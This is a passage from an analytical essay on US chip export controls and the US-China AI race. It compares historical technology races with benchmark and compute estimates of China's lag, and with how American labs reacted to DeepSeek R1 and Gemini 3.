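The United States then sped up its plans for an exascale computer, a machine that reaches 1,000 petaflops. On 28 July 2016, about five weeks after TaihuLight's debut, the Deputy Secretary of Energy approved the exascale project and asked for options for earlier delivery, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Draft Minutes* (2016). By December the project had been shortened from ten years to seven at her request, according to the committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2016). The target for the first machine moved from 2022 to 2021. The Next Platform's *US Exascale Efforts Benefit in FY 2019 Budget* dates the change to President Trump's first year, but the minutes show that it began under President Obama.

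Neither set of minutes gives a reason for the Deputy Secretary's request. When Feldman asked Paul Messina, who ran the project, about her department's motives, he wouldn't speculate (*First US Exascale Supercomputer Now On Track for 2021*, 2016). He also denied that the aim was to catch up with China, according to Nextgov's *U.S. commits $250M to spur supercomputing speeds* (2017). But in Messina and Lee's presentation to industry, *The U.S. Exascale Computing Project* (2017), the slide on international competition was entirely about China, which they said "vastly outspends the US on exascale".

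By May 2017 the U.S. government was openly citing foreign competition as a reason to fund exascale computing. The Department of Energy's *FY 2018 Congressional Budget Justification* requested money to accelerate the work "to keep pace with foreign competition" and warned of new investments "in Asia and Europe". The accompanying overview described the exascale machine planned for 2021 as "reasserting U.S. leadership". *The Meaning of the FY18 Exascale Request* (Larzelere, 2017) reports that the department requested $508 million, 77 percent more than the year before, although the administration wanted to cut about $900 million from the department's science office. The extra money came on condition that a machine be ready by 2021, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* for September 2017.

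So by 2017 foreign competition was an official reason for the acceleration, and China was the competitor officials worried about most. For the original decision in July 2016, the only evidence that competition played a part is the suggestive timing. There were also other motives. On 29 July 2015, Obama had ordered a national computing initiative that included exascale, according to NITRD's *NSCI update* (2016). That was almost a year before TaihuLight appeared. The budget request also cited new information from American manufacturers that a faster schedule was possible.

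The faster schedule hardly brought the first exascale machine forward. Aurora, the computer planned for 2021, was repeatedly delayed at Intel and didn't pass 1,000 petaflops until 2024. An Oak Ridge scientist told Congress that the department had asked for a second machine, Frontier, a year early, FedScoop reported. Frontier reached exascale in May 2022, roughly when the original plan had expected the first machines. China had reportedly been running two exascale computers since 2021 without entering them in the ranking. By then, Washington had added seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities*, 2021).

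Nothing in this case suggests that the United States eased off after denying chips to China, since the national initiative began five months later. But the case is not good evidence that the denial caused the American speed-up either. The specialists were alarmed that TaihuLight was home-made, but it would have been home-made anyway. Without the denial, China would probably also have had a 110-petaflop machine in 2015, and American officials might have hurried sooner. In the longer term, the denial affected the risks China took. After visiting Asia, John Shalf of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that China was developing three exascale prototypes at once and had little incentive to avoid risk because it had no alternative, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Meeting Minutes* (2017) for April.

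### A missile gap that didn't exist

Officials can also speed up because they greatly overestimate a rival's progress. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence analysts had few ways to count Soviet missiles. In 1957 and 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 in the early 1960s. Politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, warned that a "missile gap" was opening in Moscow's favour.

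The missile gap was in America's favour. The first Soviet long-range missile was huge and took hours to prepare, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, built only a handful of launch pads and waited for a better design. In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then the United States had several dozen long-range missiles on land and more on submarines.

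President Eisenhower had always doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes. He still approved extra money for missiles after Sputnik and brought the first Polaris missile submarine forward to 1960. Kennedy, who succeeded him in January 1961, accelerated Polaris again and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman, a missile that crews could launch from underground silos within minutes. These decisions stood after the new estimate in September. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, plus 656 missiles on Polaris submarines. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

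The American missile build-up had other causes besides fear of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The Air Force and the Navy were competing for budgets, and each could use the Soviet threat to argue for its own missile. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and would have found it awkward to cut back once in office. The final number of 1,000 Minutemen was partly a compromise, because the Air Force wanted far more. Knowing that the Soviet Union was behind may have helped McNamara hold the number down, but the build-up continued.

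In the middle of this scare, in the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's scientific advisers had told him that a halt would help preserve an American lead in warhead design. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Eisenhower accepted this limit partly because the United States was ahead. But the limit also applied to the Soviet Union, and it covered warheads, where Washington felt secure, while missile production sped up.

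### The bomb after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In 1942, though, the German army concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war. German scientists continued their research on a small scale but never got a reactor to work.

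The Allies did not learn how far Germany was from an atomic bomb until the last months of the war in Europe. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. Alsos had given it to him by late April 1945, shortly before Germany surrendered on 8 May, by finding the unfinished German reactor and most of the country's uranium.

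Work on the atomic bomb didn't slow after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed it up than they did then. They tested the first bomb ten weeks after the surrender, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after hearing that Germany had given up its bomb project. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as they had calculated. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned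 to object to its use later. A few feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, a physicist who had organised a meeting at Los Alamos about the bomb's consequences, said decades later that leaving hadn't occurred to him at the time, and that he regretted this.

The scientists' choices mattered less than the government's, and the government had other reasons to finish. It was still at war with Japan, and its planners had discussed using the bomb against the Japanese fleet as early as 1943. Some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The project had also cost nearly $2 billion, and its factories were only beginning to produce enough uranium and plutonium for weapons. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior adviser, warned President Roosevelt that Congress would investigate if the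 project produced nothing.

Because the United States still had another enemy during the wartime project, the years after the war better show how a leader behaves when it has no rival left. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, and its intelligence analysts thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet one. Many scientists went back to universities, equipment at the plutonium plant wore out, and the country had only 13 bombs in 1947. The lack of a rival seems to have slowed the program, although the whole American military was shrinking at the same time. The stockpile then rose steeply to about 170 bombs in 1949, with most of the increase coming before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August. Worsening relations with Moscow had ended the slowdown while the American technical lead was still wide. The Soviet test sped up the program further, and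 in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

### Apollo's money peaked before the landing

Apollo, the programme that put Americans on the Moon, can look like the clearest case of a leader slowing down as its rival fell back. Kennedy set the goal in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he wasn't especially interested in space for its own sake and that the race with the Soviets justified the cost. NASA's spending rose eightfold in five years and then fell by more than a quarter before anyone reached the Moon.

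| Fiscal year | NASA spending (billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation) | Share of all federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.7 | 0.8% |
| 1962 | 1.3 | 1.2% |
| 1963 | 2.6 | 2.3% |
| 1964 | 4.2 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5.1 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5.9 | 4.4% |
| 1967 | 5.4 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4.7 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 4.3 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3.4 | 1.6% |

At the time, the US fiscal year began on 1 July of the previous calendar year, so the Moon landing on 20 July 1969 fell at the start of fiscal 1970.

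The Soviet Union did fall behind in these years. It had led in early spaceflight, but its government didn't formally commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, died in January 1966, and its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights. In 1967 American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet landing attempt in 1970 or 1971, and in April 1968 they moved the most likely date to 1972.

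But NASA's funding began to fall too early for those estimates to explain the decline. In 1964, when the Soviet Union still seemed to be ahead, Congress voted NASA its largest budget, for fiscal 1965. Spending peaked a year later because agencies pay bills after they get the money. A large construction project also costs the most in the middle, which for NASA was when contractors were designing rockets and building factories and launch pads. By 1967 most of that work was finished.

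The Vietnam War added to the pressure, costing more than $20 billion a year by 1968, over four times NASA's budget. That June, Congress raised taxes to pay for the war and required $6 billion in cuts to other spending. President Johnson and Congress mostly protected the Moon landing and instead cut NASA's later plans, such as building more Moon rockets and a space station. NASA cancelled three further landings in 1970. Congress wanted savings because of the war, but the lack of a Soviet challenger probably helped it feel free to take them from space. Apollo is better evidence that a government stops funding the next goal after winning a race than that it slows down before reaching the first one.

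NASA twice changed the pace of the Apollo programme in line with how close its Soviet rival seemed, but each time it had another strong reason. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crews for 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. It could accept the delay partly because a Soviet landing seemed years away, though after three deaths it might have stopped in any case. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, earlier than scheduled, mainly because the landing craft was late and NASA didn't want to waste a flight. Reports that the Soviet Union might soon send people around the Moon made the idea more attractive.

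### From government programmes to AI companies

In these cases, leaders sped up when they feared a close rival more reliably than they slowed down when they found that the rival was far behind. The United States built weapons in response to a supposed missile gap and kept building them after the gap had disappeared. The bomb project was already directed at a second enemy before the first was gone. By the time officials learned that a rival was far behind, they had usually paid for the factories, and other people had found uses for what the factories made. The clearest slowdowns came after the leader had reached its goal, when the war or the Moon race was over. This pattern is only a tendency, since it rests on four cases, all American and all famous because someone rushed.

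AI labs resemble these programmes in some ways. They have committed huge sums to data centres that they can't easily put to other uses, and good news about China wouldn't cancel those commitments. But they have no goal like the Moon landing, after which they could declare the job done. Each new model leads to a better one that customers will pay for, so a slowdown like the one after Apollo is less likely.

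American AI labs also compete with one another, whereas NASA had no American competitor. The missile programmes are a closer comparison, because the Air Force and the Navy kept pressing for their own weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union was doing. But one government paid for both and could settle the dispute by deciding how many missiles to buy. No single customer has that power over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Investors could withdraw money faster than Congress usually does, but they would do so because AI no longer looked profitable, and a weaker Chinese industry might make American labs look more profitable.

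The historical cases apply more directly to the US government, which decides whether to subsidise AI, regulate it or agree limits with China. In the missile case, the government acted for years on imagined Soviet strength because nobody could see what the Soviets had. Officials today can measure some of China's progress by downloading its open-weight models and testing them. They can't test models that Chinese labs keep private, so a scare like the one after Sputnik remains possible even if the controls have kept China well behind.

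## How far the controls have held China back

Export controls can reduce the pressure on American labs only if they delay Chinese ones. The best Chinese models have usually trailed the best American ones by six to eight months, but some of that gap would exist without the controls, because Chinese labs also have less money. The controls probably account for a few months of the gap. More than 40% of China's compute has come from chips that Chinese companies rented abroad or smuggled in, and the US government did not act against the rentals until November 2026.

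### How researchers measure the gap

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

These figures have a wide margin of error. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the 7.4-point difference equals a little over six months of progress. But the range of plausible scores for DeepSeek's model ran from 141.0 to 147.2, which would put the gap between four months and nine and a half. That range is too wide for a single new model to show whether a policy has added two or three months to the gap.

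The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result by another method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treated AI models like students sitting an exam. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

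p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI estimates that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a gap of only about two months, largely because DeepSeek chose different benchmarks. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Scores on private tests are harder to inflate, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance.

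Epoch AI and CAISI both measure the American lead by public release dates, which can understate it. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate.

The measured gap also depends on when someone measures it. A strong Chinese release can close much of the gap in a day, but the gap then grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. The same difference in scores can also give two different lags in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. Closed models had gained them in four because they had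 improved faster than usual.

A single model can shift opinion sharply, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did after its release in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A joint US-UK assessment found K3 well below the latest American models in cybersecurity (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026).

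By the end of the year, the American lead looked about the same as before. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

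### From a ratio of chips to a lead in months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), which wants tighter controls, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP used the Epoch index to work out how capabilities had risen with compute in the past, and concluded that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, as ChinaTalk explains. The measured lead is about half as long, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's outputs.

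An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally, each adds 13/4, or 3.25, months to the lead. The table uses that rate to show the leads IFP's method would predict for other ratios if there were no distillation.

| Situation | US advantage in compute | Expected US lead |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's estimate for the top labs | 16 times | 13 months |
| Chinese labs lose a third of their compute | 24 times | 15 months |
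| Chinese labs lose half of their compute | 32 times | 16 months |
| Chinese labs double their compute | 8 times | 10 months |

Washington would therefore have to cut Chinese labs' compute a great deal to gain much time. Halving it would gain only about three months.

The 13-month figure also depends on whose chips IFP counted. The AI Futures Project estimated that China has about 15 percent of the world's AI compute and countries other than the United States and China have 10 percent. That leaves the United States with 75 percent, five times China's share. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio implies a lead of seven and a half months, which is close to the measured gap and would leave almost nothing for distillation to explain. Comparing countries instead of labs therefore nearly halves the estimated lead, though comparing labs probably makes more sense because a few labs build the frontier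 models.

Nobody has a reliable count of China's chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign rentals, and estimated a total equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second estimate, based on the computing that China's models seemed to need, was almost the same, though ChinaTalk admitted that it involved a lot of guesswork. By October, IFP's estimate was 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

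Estimates of how much compute gets around the controls vary too. IFP attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggling, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the share at about a third at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Rented chips matter more for frontier models than their share of China's compute suggests, because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they make up a fifth of that compute but a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese labs trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can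 get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. China therefore stayed within six to eight months of the United States partly by using chips that the controls were meant to deny it, and a well-enforced ban might hold it back further.

### How much of the gap comes from the controls

Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, a few months after the first broad rules, so it doesn't show the gap before the controls. The gap has been fairly steady since then, which could mean that the controls stopped China from catching up or that they made little difference. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful", but it has a commercial interest in keeping them.

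Chinese labs would have less compute than American labs even if they could buy any chip, because they have less money. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

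Figures from the AI Futures Project allow a rough estimate of how much of the US lead comes from the controls and how much from higher spending. It tentatively estimates that the controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by 60 percent. It also cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply that US companies could buy 6.4 times as much compute. Without the controls, the same spending would still buy them four times as much. At 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the expected US lead would shrink from about nine months to six and a half, so the controls account for a little over two months.

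That calculation probably understates their effect, because it treats Chinese spending as fixed, and companies that can't get the chips they want will spend less on chips. By May 2026, buyers with Chinese ties had requested 3.4 million H200s and similar chips. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so filling all those requests would have raised IFP's total for China from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to about 8 million. By the same rule, that extra compute is equivalent to two to three months of progress. Buyers may have asked for more than they needed because they expected the government to refuse part of their request.

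Neither calculation includes the ban on chipmaking tools, without which Chinese factories might now be making much better chips, or the experiments that Chinese labs couldn't run, which might have led them to better training methods. These omissions could make the estimates too low. Distillation could make them too high, since it lets a lab recover some of the progress it loses for lack of chips. Two or three months is therefore only a rough guess, but it is much less than the 12 months in the earlier example, where the controls widened the gap from six months to 18. A delay that short gives American labs little extra time for caution, and they could easily overlook it because the gap also shifts with each new release.

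A shortage of compute is also one reason Chinese companies focus less on AGI, according to Brookings. Benchmark results don't show whether a lab gave up on the largest models because it couldn't get the chips or never wanted to build them.

Benchmarks also don't show whether a lab has enough chips to serve its customers. In mid-2025, chip restrictions hurt Chinese labs most when they tried to run finished models, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Days after launching its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot apologised for how slow it was. A lab that can't serve many users takes less business from its American competitors, even if its model scores well. Releasing a model's weights partly solves the problem, because hosting companies in other countries can then run the model on chips that the lab can't buy.

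### What the November rule has changed

The rule on remote access is the best test so far of what happens when the United States closes a major loophole. ChinaTalk found that 94 percent of the overseas compute Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, so much of it should be easy for BIS to find. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS had returned the applications without acting on them. Oracle had also cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. The rule also closes a route by which chip factories could clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, which has led TSMC and Samsung to pause some shipments to Chinese customers.

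Chinese companies could get around the rule in several ways. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also has an exemption for recommendation systems. If BIS interprets that exemption broadly, much of the capacity at the two largest Johor sites could escape the rule, because their operator gets 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company that is probably ByteDance. An analyst told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might also lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

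ChinaTalk estimates that every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops will put China's frontier compute a little more than a month behind schedule by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop about half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. The delay in capability should be shorter than the delay in compute, because labs also improve their methods and learn from others. Using IFP's conversion of compute into months of lead, even losing all the rented chips, which provide a third of China's frontier compute, would lengthen the American lead by only about two months.

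Chinese companies expect delays and shortages of computing power. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later than planned. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. These warnings carry some weight because both companies gave them to investors, whom they had reason to reassure.

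Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A source close to Moonshot said that losing all its overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

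The rule can't explain all of Z.ai's delay. It took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for some existing operators, and developers usually do most of a model's training well before its release. Companies that rent out chips may have stopped earlier because they expected the rule, and Tom's Hardware reports that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. But American labs were also making distillation harder. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that this would probably hurt some Chinese labs sooner than losing rented chips would, because they use other models' outputs to refine a model near the end of its development. He expects the loss of rented chips to matter more for the long initial training runs behind each new flagship model.

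A nine-month gap is so far only a forecast. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September. Tom's Hardware starts from that estimate and says the gap would grow to nine months if barriers to distillation slowed Chinese labs further. This mixes open-weight models with Chinese ones, and the further slowdown may not happen.

A nine-month gap could also be temporary. If China is six months behind and its next major model arrives three months late, the measured gap will reach nine months just before the release, and the model might then close most of it. To see whether the rule has slowed China, researchers will have to compare several Chinese and American releases in 2027, preferably on private tests.

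### Whether Chinese chips can fill the hole

How long any delay lasts depends mainly on Huawei and the factories that supply it. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power. At that rate, Huawei would need about 16 months to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China rents for frontier work, if it supplied nobody else.

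Huawei may not be able to repeat even that output with Chinese parts alone. Its processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 2026 chips will use HBM made in China. About 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. The other 750,000 probably use a slower type of memory, which is better suited to part of the work of answering users than to training.

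CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. The Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of what it makes is usable. Epoch AI expects growth in Chinese memory production to cut Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Combining the two leads, Huawei would produce only about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 if it used Chinese memory alone.

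The processors themselves are also limited. SMIC still has no EUV machines, and its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship one. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind until at least then.

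SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about the factories and estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC devoted all of that capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of processors a year. But those processors can't be used for AI without memory attached, so as long as memory is scarce, both this forecast and Epoch AI's lower one could be right.

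The Council on Foreign Relations deliberately assumed very high Huawei output, reaching four million chips in 2027. It still projected that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster. China could therefore have far more compute every year and still fall further behind the United States in chips.

The bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. That increase would not necessarily mean the end of the shortage, because the figure is a share of the processors China obtains. If foreign supply stopped, the domestic share would reach 100 percent even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before.

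The first good evidence should come in 2027. Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early that year, according to ServerNews. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

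Until then, the largest Chinese companies can draw on their stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have less to fall back on. They don't make a profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. If one of them ran out of money during the shortage, or its engineers left for jobs with better access to chips, more chips in 2028 would come too late to save it.

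## How US labs and the US government have reacted to China's distance

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has varied by several months since 2023. This allows a rough test of whether American labs speed up when a Chinese rival gets close and slow down when it falls further behind.

The best-known swing in American opinion about China's distance began on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models in the world, at a small fraction of the price. Many Americans who had assumed that China was well behind suddenly thought it had caught up.

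### After DeepSeek's R1

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive on 27 January and wrote "we will pull up some releases", meaning OpenAI would bring them forward, according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. But he also wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its existing research plan. The Hill described him as less concerned than some others in and around the industry. A few days later, he admitted on Reddit that OpenAI had lost some of its lead, the technology journalist Javier Pastor reported.

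It is hard to find a release that OpenAI brought forward. Its next model, o3-mini, came out on 31 January, but Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1, that it would ship in a couple of weeks. BGR guessed that his promise to bring releases forward referred to the larger o3 model. But in February he said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He reversed that decision in April, when o3 came out, and GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI may have hurried deep research, a research assistant it launched on 2 February, but it had not announced a launch date to compare with.

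R1 seems to have had more effect on what OpenAI gave away. On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, the first reasoning model OpenAI had offered them. R1 showed users its reasoning in full, and in early February OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's. Altman also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI announced an open-weight model in March and released it in August, but an expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) did not think the plan was a big reaction to DeepSeek. These changes helped OpenAI compete for users and programmers, but they didn't make its best models more capable.

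Meta's engineers reportedly set up several "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had kept its costs down, after R1 outperformed Meta's own open-weight models. Google released cheaper versions of its Gemini 2.0 models in early February, but it had introduced that family in December, before R1 came out.

Investors at first expected R1 to reduce American spending on AI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours, because cheap training seemed to mean labs would need fewer chips. But the largest technology companies kept spending. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for data centres before R1 came out, and Meta announced investment of $60 billion to $65 billion four days after the release. Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors on 29 January that it was too early to know what R1 meant for spending. In early February, Alphabet said it would invest about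 $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion.

Companies plan data centres and order chips long before they use them, so DeepSeek can't have shaped these budgets much in two weeks. It could have influenced the 2026 budgets, but by then each company was also responding to customer demand and its American competitors' spending. The budgets don't show how much each factor contributed to the increase.

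### Alarms about American competitors

American labs have reacted more strongly to one another than to Chinese labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about three weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Google moved teams onto AI products and brought its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, back into strategy meetings. It announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had worked separately for years.

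Three years later, OpenAI declared its own code red. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, which beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. On 1 December, Altman told staff in a memo to focus on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising and assistants for shopping and health, and encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT team. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, reportedly earlier than planned.

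| Event | Company reacting | Changes to staff and projects | Next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google | Moved teams, recalled its founders, later merged its two labs | Bard, announced after ten weeks |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | OpenAI | No publicly known reorganisation | o3-mini, on the schedule announced before R1 |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | OpenAI | Postponed other products, moved staff to ChatGPT | GPT-5.2, reportedly brought forward |

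OpenAI's two reactions make the best comparison, because the same company under the same chief executive faced a Chinese challenger and an American one within a year. It reorganised its work for the American one, but that threat was also larger. R1 came close to OpenAI's best model, whereas Gemini 3 overtook it, and Google could promote Gemini to the billions of people who already used its search engine and phones. OpenAI might also declare a code red if a Chinese lab overtook it. But it didn't reorganise when a Chinese lab got close, which is the situation the controls affect.

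A code red also doesn't necessarily speed up progress at the frontier. Altman's memo asked for a faster, more reliable and more personal ChatGPT, and some of the people who worked on these improvements left other projects. Releasing a model two weeks early lets the public see it sooner, but the next model won't arrive sooner unless research also speeds up.

### What the capability index can show

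Epoch AI estimates that the top score on its Capabilities Index began rising about 90 percent faster around April 2024. If R1 had made American labs work much faster, their models should have begun improving faster in 2025. The change came nine months before R1, when few people in the United States thought Chinese labs were close. A likelier cause is that labs were learning to train models to reason, which led to o1 later that year.

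Epoch AI's scores for four leading OpenAI models give a rough idea of the pace before and after R1:

| Period | Rise in score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1 (December 2024) | 125.8 to 142.3 | 9.5 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 142.3 to 150 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 150 to 167 | 16 |

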